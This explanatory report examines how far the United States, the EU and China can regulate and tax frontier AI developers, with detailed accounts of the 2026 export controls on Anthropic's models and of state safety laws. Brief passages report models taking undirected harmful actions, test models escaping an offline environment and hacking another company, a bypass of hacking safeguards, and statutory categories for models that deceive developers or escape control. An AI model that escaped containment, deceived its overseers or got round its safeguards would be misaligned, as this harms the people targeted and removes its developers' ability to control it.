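# How far the United States, the European Union and China can regulate and tax frontier AI developers

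## Frontier AI developers and the ways a government can reach them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Of about a dozen such companies, five are American and nearly all the others are Chinese. Europe has one, Mistral, in France. Laws that single these companies out usually define them by how much computing power they use to train a model, and sometimes also by their revenue.

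Governments want power over frontier AI developers partly for safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, begins the list of risks in its share prospectus by admitting that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed, a passage quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Governments also want money, since a great deal of new wealth is collecting in very few places. The United States, the European Union and China are the three powers with a realistic chance of enforcing rules or taxes on these companies, and their positions differ a lot.

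### Where the companies are

| Developer | Models | Head office | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, which runs ChatGPT | San Francisco | Private, with a share listing expected in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude | San Francisco | Public since November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini | Mountain View, California | Part of Alphabet, a public company |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Menlo Park, California | Public |
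| xAI | Grok | Starbase, Texas | Part of SpaceX, public since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Private, an offshoot of a hedge fund |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou | Public, in New York and Hong Kong |
| Zhipu | GLM | Beijing | Public, in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai | Public, in Hong Kong |
| Mistral | Mistral | Paris | Private |

Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent also train strong models in China.

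The chips are even more concentrated than the head offices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the large groups of processors that do most AI work, and China held 15%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the same shares for 2025–26 and puts the EU below 5%. These estimates are ageing, but nothing suggests that Europe has caught up. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

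Who owns the chips matters as well as where they are. By Epoch AI's count, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many frontier developers rent from them. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

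Capital has gathered in California. The state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*. (The newspaper calls this about 90% of the US total and also three times what every other state raised together. Those figures don't agree, but either way the share is at least three-quarters.)

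Customers are the most spread out. ChatGPT's search function alone had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That number is a poor guide to what OpenAI would lose by leaving Europe, though, because most of its revenue now comes from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Many of the Chinese developers' models are open-weight, so foreign users can download the trained parameters and run the models without dealing with the company again.

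### What gives a government a hold on a company

Incorporation is the oldest basis for a government's authority over a developer. A company exists under some government's law, and that government decides what its directors owe to shareholders and which courts can always hear a case against it. In the United States, the states make most of these decisions, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. But incorporation can give a government little practical power over a company. Alibaba's parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, whose government could not realistically direct how Alibaba trains Qwen.

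A company's physical presence usually gives a government more power over it. Where a company has staff, offices or machines, courts can summon the staff, inspectors can examine the machines, and bailiffs can seize property if the company refuses to pay. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a company is normally "at home", and so open to any lawsuit, both where it is incorporated and where it has its main place of business. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main place of business in California.

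A government can also require companies to follow its rules as a condition of selling in its territory. Most EU technology law works this way. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and go into many products) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines, applies on the same basis and adds duties for services with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT in that group on 31 August 2026. Fines under this act can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide sales. Companies that are not American can be fined too, and Search Engine Journal reports a €550 million fine against AliExpress, which belongs to the same group as Qwen.

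Harm is a more contested ground for jurisdiction. In 1945 a US appeals court held, in a case against the aluminium company Alcoa, that American competition law could apply to agreements foreigners made abroad if the agreements were intended to affect American trade and did affect it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar test in a case about the chipmaker Intel. Harm could become a much more important ground with AI, because a model can act far from its developer. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California later sued OpenAI over the incident. California did not need to rely on harm alone, because OpenAI is in San Francisco, but if an escaped model hacked computers in another country, that country might have little other basis for acting against the developer.

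A government can also use a company's dependence by withholding something the company needs, although dependence isn't really a basis for jurisdiction in international law. The clearest case is the American treatment of Huawei. In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners, to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, without any American official having to go to Taiwan or China.

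### Anthropic and the three governments

Anthropic shows how unevenly these grounds fall, partly because its stock-market listing obliged it to publish so much.

The United States has all of these ways to reach Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation, San Francisco as its head office and the Nasdaq as its exchange. It had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the filing. Nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales were in the United States, and 47% of all sales went through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). An order to Amazon and Google would therefore have reached almost half of Anthropic's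 sales without an order to Anthropic itself.

The US government can also reach Anthropic through its suppliers. Mint reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, and all but one of the eight large contractors it names are American. The exception is Nscale, which is British. Anthropic has warned investors about US export controls on chips and about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*). The Commerce Department can also require a licence before the models go to foreigners.

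Big shareholders give governments less influence over a developer than the size of their investments would suggest. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and Amazon has put in at least $13 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, but the shares that Anthropic issues to its business partners mostly carry no votes. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. TSMC has agreed to buy some of the non-voting shares, but this gives Taiwan no say in the company.

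The EU has a solid claim over Anthropic through its sales there and a smaller one through its subsidiaries. Anthropic also offered its shares to the public in parts of Europe, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, which brings in European securities law. If Anthropic left the EU, it would lose only part of its revenue from outside the United States, which was a little over a third of its total in 2025 and also came from Britain, Japan, India and the rest of the world. Europe does have one strong source of leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on ASML's export licences.

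China has few ways to reach Anthropic, which is not a Chinese company and does not offer Claude in China. Some people there probably use it anyway. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, but that figure covers customers everywhere, not just in China. Mint thinks they likely include other AI labs training on Claude's answers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 claims authority over data handling abroad that harms Chinese security or Chinese citizens, but it is hard to see what Chinese officials could do to a company with nothing in China. Their best leverage is indirect. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip factories need, and a crisis over Taiwan would threaten the supply of nearly every chip Anthropic uses.

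For DeepSeek the positions of Washington and Beijing are close to reversed, except that American control over chips still bites.

### Authority, ability, will and tax

Having a ground is only the start, and people who argue about AI regulation often slide between four separate questions.

A government has legal authority over a company if a valid rule covers it. States have wide freedom to write such rules. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its laws to conduct abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

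Having legal authority over a developer is separate from being able to enforce it. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data in January 2025, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the models remained free to download. Enforcement can also be difficult when the developer is local. California has authority over OpenAI by any test, and it served the company with a subpoena in September 2026. Yet when the state attorney general's office sued, it said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported.

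A government's reach also depends on its willingness to use its powers. AI investment helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus, so the state would put its own income at some risk by suing OpenAI. In Europe, the Commission's fines under the Digital Services Act total €870 million across all companies and years. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects roughly $35 billion in revenue for 2026, so the Act's 6% ceiling would allow a fine of about $2.1 billion for OpenAI alone. A maximum penalty is weak evidence of what a regulator will do, although the modest total doesn't prove that the Commission is timid, since the law is young and some companies change their conduct before they are fined.

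The power to tax follows different rules from the power to regulate. The Commission can fine OpenAI but cannot levy an income tax on it. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only where the company has a fixed place of business there, so a government may have full authority to regulate a Californian developer but almost no claim on its profits. A profit tax also raises nothing from a company that makes no profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. So far, the wealth lies mainly in the companies' valuations.

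### Who makes the rules, enforces them and taxes

In the United States, Congress passes federal law and federal agencies carry it out. The Commerce Department runs export controls, the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees companies that sell shares. States can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them (preemption), and their attorneys general can sue. Courts can strike down state and federal measures. Congress sets federal taxes, which the Internal Revenue Service collects, and most states tax companies as well.

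In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, adopt them. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. National regulators share other work. For example, the Commission and Ireland's media regulator together oversee ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Companies can appeal to the EU's courts. Taxing companies is a national power, and an EU-wide tax law normally needs all 27 governments to agree.

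In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of policy. The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws, while the State Council (the cabinet) and the ministries issue binding measures that rank below those laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees AI services offered to the public, often jointly with other ministries. Companies can sue an agency, but the courts, like the agencies, answer to the Party. The central government decides what taxes exist and shares the revenue with the provinces.

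### The rival views

Observers who agree on most of these facts still draw different conclusions. Some hold that Washington has the decisive powers because the leading companies and most of their chips are American. Others look to the American states, especially California, to regulate while Congress debates. Defenders of the European approach think a rich market of about 450 million people gives the EU enough leverage to bind companies that have no office there. Many people believe Beijing has a stronger power, direct command over its own developers. More pessimistic observers think the developers have already outgrown all of these governments' ability to control them.

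## The view that Washington holds the decisive powers

People who hold this view judge a government's power by whether it can make a developer switch off a model. Most frontier models run as online services on computers that the developer owns or rents, so stopping one requires an order that the people running those computers will obey. The EU can ban a service from its own market and fine the company later, but on this view only the American government can turn an American model off worldwide, because the companies, their staff and most of their chip supply fall under its laws. In June 2026 a single letter from the US Commerce Department had that effect.

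### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it to far fewer customers.

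On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons, according to a copy obtained by Bloomberg. In export law a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the letter covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's own offices in San Francisco as well as customers in Paris or Delhi.

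Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a named activity. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), officials had used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. There was no known earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

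Read literally, the letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. People sign up with an email address and can hide their location with cheap software. Within hours the company turned off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie suggests in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and the outage did give many American businesses a reason to complain.

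The security concern was a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the two sides' disagreement about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same ones. The Commerce Department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had little information with which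 to judge the dispute.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that a list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable. For a few days, federal officials were approving a commercial product's customers by name.

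On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the conditions in his letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald adds that the department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic accepted these terms, which no statute or published rule contains, to get its best product back.

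Probably no other government could have done this. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it had no power to keep the model off the market, let alone to turn it off in California. European customers lost Fable at the same moment as American ones, and the European Commission had no part in the decision. The letter also affected Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and over time would make it very difficult for American developers to hire foreign talent. If Anthropic had refused, officials could have turned to Amazon and Google, which sell its models through their clouds.

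### Voluntary review, with the letter in the background

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such action. The order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version on 21 May because he thought it might weaken America's lead over China, according to Matt O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). The main change was to how long officials could have a model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm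 BGR.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had to design the scheme by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

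On paper, a developer can refuse a government request to limit a release, but OpenAI agreed to one. It previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June and released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". There is no sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter of its own, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

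Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, more or less confirmed the connection in July when he testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (S&P Global, 2026). When the Democrat Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the route in the June order now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

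GPT-5.6 is probably better evidence for the Washington view than Fable, because a government order can be overturned in court, while a company that complies with a request has nothing to appeal. The administration was also pressing Meta, which in late June was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models for review. But OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of sales, while its closest rival's best models were also off the market. Nobody knows whether a company would agree as readily to a year's delay.

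### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

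Lutnick used the regulation in an odd way. The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign person in the world without saying which military use worried him. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in an analysis carried by Mondaq (2026), accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they call the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

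A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a question, a computer in the United States works out the answer, and only text crosses the border. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay in the United States. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and much of the cloud industry relies on them.

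Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best argument that access to a model is a release is probably distillation, in which a rival developer puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. If that sort of extraction doesn't turn access into a release, it is not obvious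 why distillation should.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that a model's answer could itself be an export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to make. To defend a total ban using this theory, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

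Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This argument is weaker than it looks, since legislators often write bills to remove a doubt. But together with the three advisory opinions, the bill suggests that most people in the field, including BIS, had understood the law differently until 12 June.

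On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it told the court that losing Fable threatened its existence, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company asked the judge to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Access was then restored. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from the firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the suit and the case was dismissed. No judge has ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Any new challenge would also face an obstacle, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control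 decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary federal decisions.

The government's internal process was also limited. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not had an interagency review and did not need one. He said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that the technical assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

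On the arguments so far, the letter looks vulnerable in court, at least as a ban on every foreign user. This did not help Anthropic in June, because the controls lasted eighteen days and a lawsuit over a new question of export law would normally take far longer, unless a judge granted an emergency order.

### The Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic

The Commerce letter was the administration's second attempt in four months to force Anthropic to comply. In the first, the Defense Department used its power as a customer.

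The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms of use barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Later that year the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused he would declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

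Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. This could have been devastating, because Amazon and Google are both defence contractors and Anthropic depends on them for computing power as well as for sales. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had never before applied to an American company. He used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

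Anthropic won in California, where on 27 August the judge set aside the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the military was running it. The judge also found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that officials had denied it a hearing beforehand. She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures had begun. She also struck down the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but accepted that the department could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

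In Washington, the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. It upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-to-one majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the government had acted against Anthropic because of the contract dispute, not its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should carry the same hostile sense as the words around it. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked.

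The Washington ruling leaves a narrower ban in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems, and contractors may not use it on defence contracts, though they can sell it to others or use it for other work. It is unclear whether the ban covers uses such as a contractor's accounting software with Claude built in. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let this and later administrations punish any company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Jared Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's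 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This is a mixed result for the Washington view. The designation failed to change Anthropic's conduct. The company kept its two restrictions, and the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Federal buying gives Washington little leverage over a company that sells mostly to private businesses. The total ban on contractors would have given it much more, but that ban did not survive the California case. But the appeals judges deferred a good deal to the executive on national security. When they refused to pause the ban in April, they weighed money lost by one company against judges managing military supplies during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label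 as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

### The other federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, allows the president to make companies accept orders that national defence requires and fill them ahead of other customers. No one has tested whether it would also let him demand a version of a model that its maker refuses to offer, and Anthropic would surely have argued that the order rewrote its product and compelled its speech. Because the act is mainly a tool for getting things made, it is more useful for obtaining a model than for stopping one. Its provisions on gathering information may matter more for safety. In 2023 President Biden relied on them when he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

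Emergency powers also have limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him the power. A president who tried to take over a frontier developer without a statute would have to overcome that precedent.

Foreign-investment review lets the government limit foreign ownership of AI developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller stakes in sensitive technology, and the president can block or undo a deal. This could keep a hostile state from buying into an American developer, but it doesn't apply to models whose owners are American. The process can also be slow. In August 2020 Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business,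 but ByteDance gave up majority control only in January 2026, after Congress had passed a law to force a sale.

Chip controls are the main federal power over Chinese developers. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also apply to factories in Taiwan, as they did in the Huawei case. The controls raise the cost of training the next model and limit how many customers a developer can serve. They cannot switch off a model that already exists, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have continued to release strong models. The policy has shifted with the administration's trade aims. In April 2025 officials required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and by July they had promised to grant the licences. They have since allowed sales of better chips in return for a share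 of the revenue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose powers are the most ordinary, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and demand documents from them, as it did in an investigation of OpenAI that began in 2023. It has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy face-recognition algorithms built from users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It also needs a deceived or injured consumer, and there may be none until a dangerous but honestly described model causes harm. Its priorities also change with the White House. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the president's AI Action Plan had called for a review of such orders.

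### What the view leaves out

The administration used its strongest powers on one company, Anthropic, which it had already fallen out with. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth welcomed the June letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, treats the letter as selective use of the law against a disfavoured firm and as the compulsory preclearance that Trump's own order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The evidence of a political motive is weaker for June than for February, because in June there was a real security report, the controls ended as soon as the two sides had a deal, and OpenAI had to limit its own release that month.

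Little about the process was public. The Commerce Department has published no criteria, so developers do not know what would prompt another letter. The department could publish criteria without new legislation. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could use an existing holding category for newly controlled items to set technical thresholds for all developers at once. Anthropic partly agrees with the government, despite their quarrel. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal power to block the release of dangerous models, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Bills in Congress would create a similar power, but none had become law by early December 2026.

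Export controls also miss some of the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. They apply when something reaches a foreign person. A developer that kept a dangerous model in-house and let only American staff use it would have no export to license, and Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. Open-weight models are also a problem because, as Reddie observes, nobody can practically contain a model once anyone can download it. A letter sent to the developer after release would come too late.

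Using the power could also weaken it. Foreign customers learned in June that an American official could cut them off overnight without giving a reason, and R Street argues that this encourages other countries to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere. For now they have few alternatives, since nearly all the other frontier developers are Chinese. If that changes, future letters from the Commerce Department will affect fewer people.

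The greatest weakness is that almost all of this depends on what the president wants. The Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's export rule on model weights as a burden on innovation, then thirteen months later shut down a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned on the day Trump signed the June order that so much discretion could become a weapon against companies like Anthropic. A president can also choose to do nothing. No federal law requires the Commerce Department or the NSA to stop a frontier model they believe is dangerous, and neither do the voluntary commitments that six large companies made at the White House in September. State legislators have cited this gap as a reason to write their own laws.

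## The view that American states can do the job

Four of the five American frontier developers have their head offices in California, so the state legislature can regulate them as local businesses. Other states can set conditions for companies that sell to their residents, and no large developer is likely to stop selling to New York's banks and law firms over a reporting rule. The states have also been willing to act while Congress has not. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but many of them were "captive to special interests".

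Few defenders of the state laws claim that a state could switch off a model overnight, as the Commerce Department did. They make a more modest case, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Rules written too early may lock in bad policy, and rules written too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's answer is to let the companies design their own safety practices, make them publish those practices, and give officials some means of checking. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the state agency that receives the companies' incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested.)

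### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law aimed at frontier developers. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. All these developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. "Large" frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

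A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects model weights from theft. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

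The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only in-house, which export controls miss. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Developers have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

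- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Staff who work on these risks are legally protected when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act. They can sue if they suffer retaliation, and once they show that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. An engineer who comes across a problem but isn't responsible for safety isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law may help.

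The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or report, make false statements, or break their own framework. Penalizing a broken framework turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. But the company writes those promises itself and can weaken them later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

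### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the definitions and both thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
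| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
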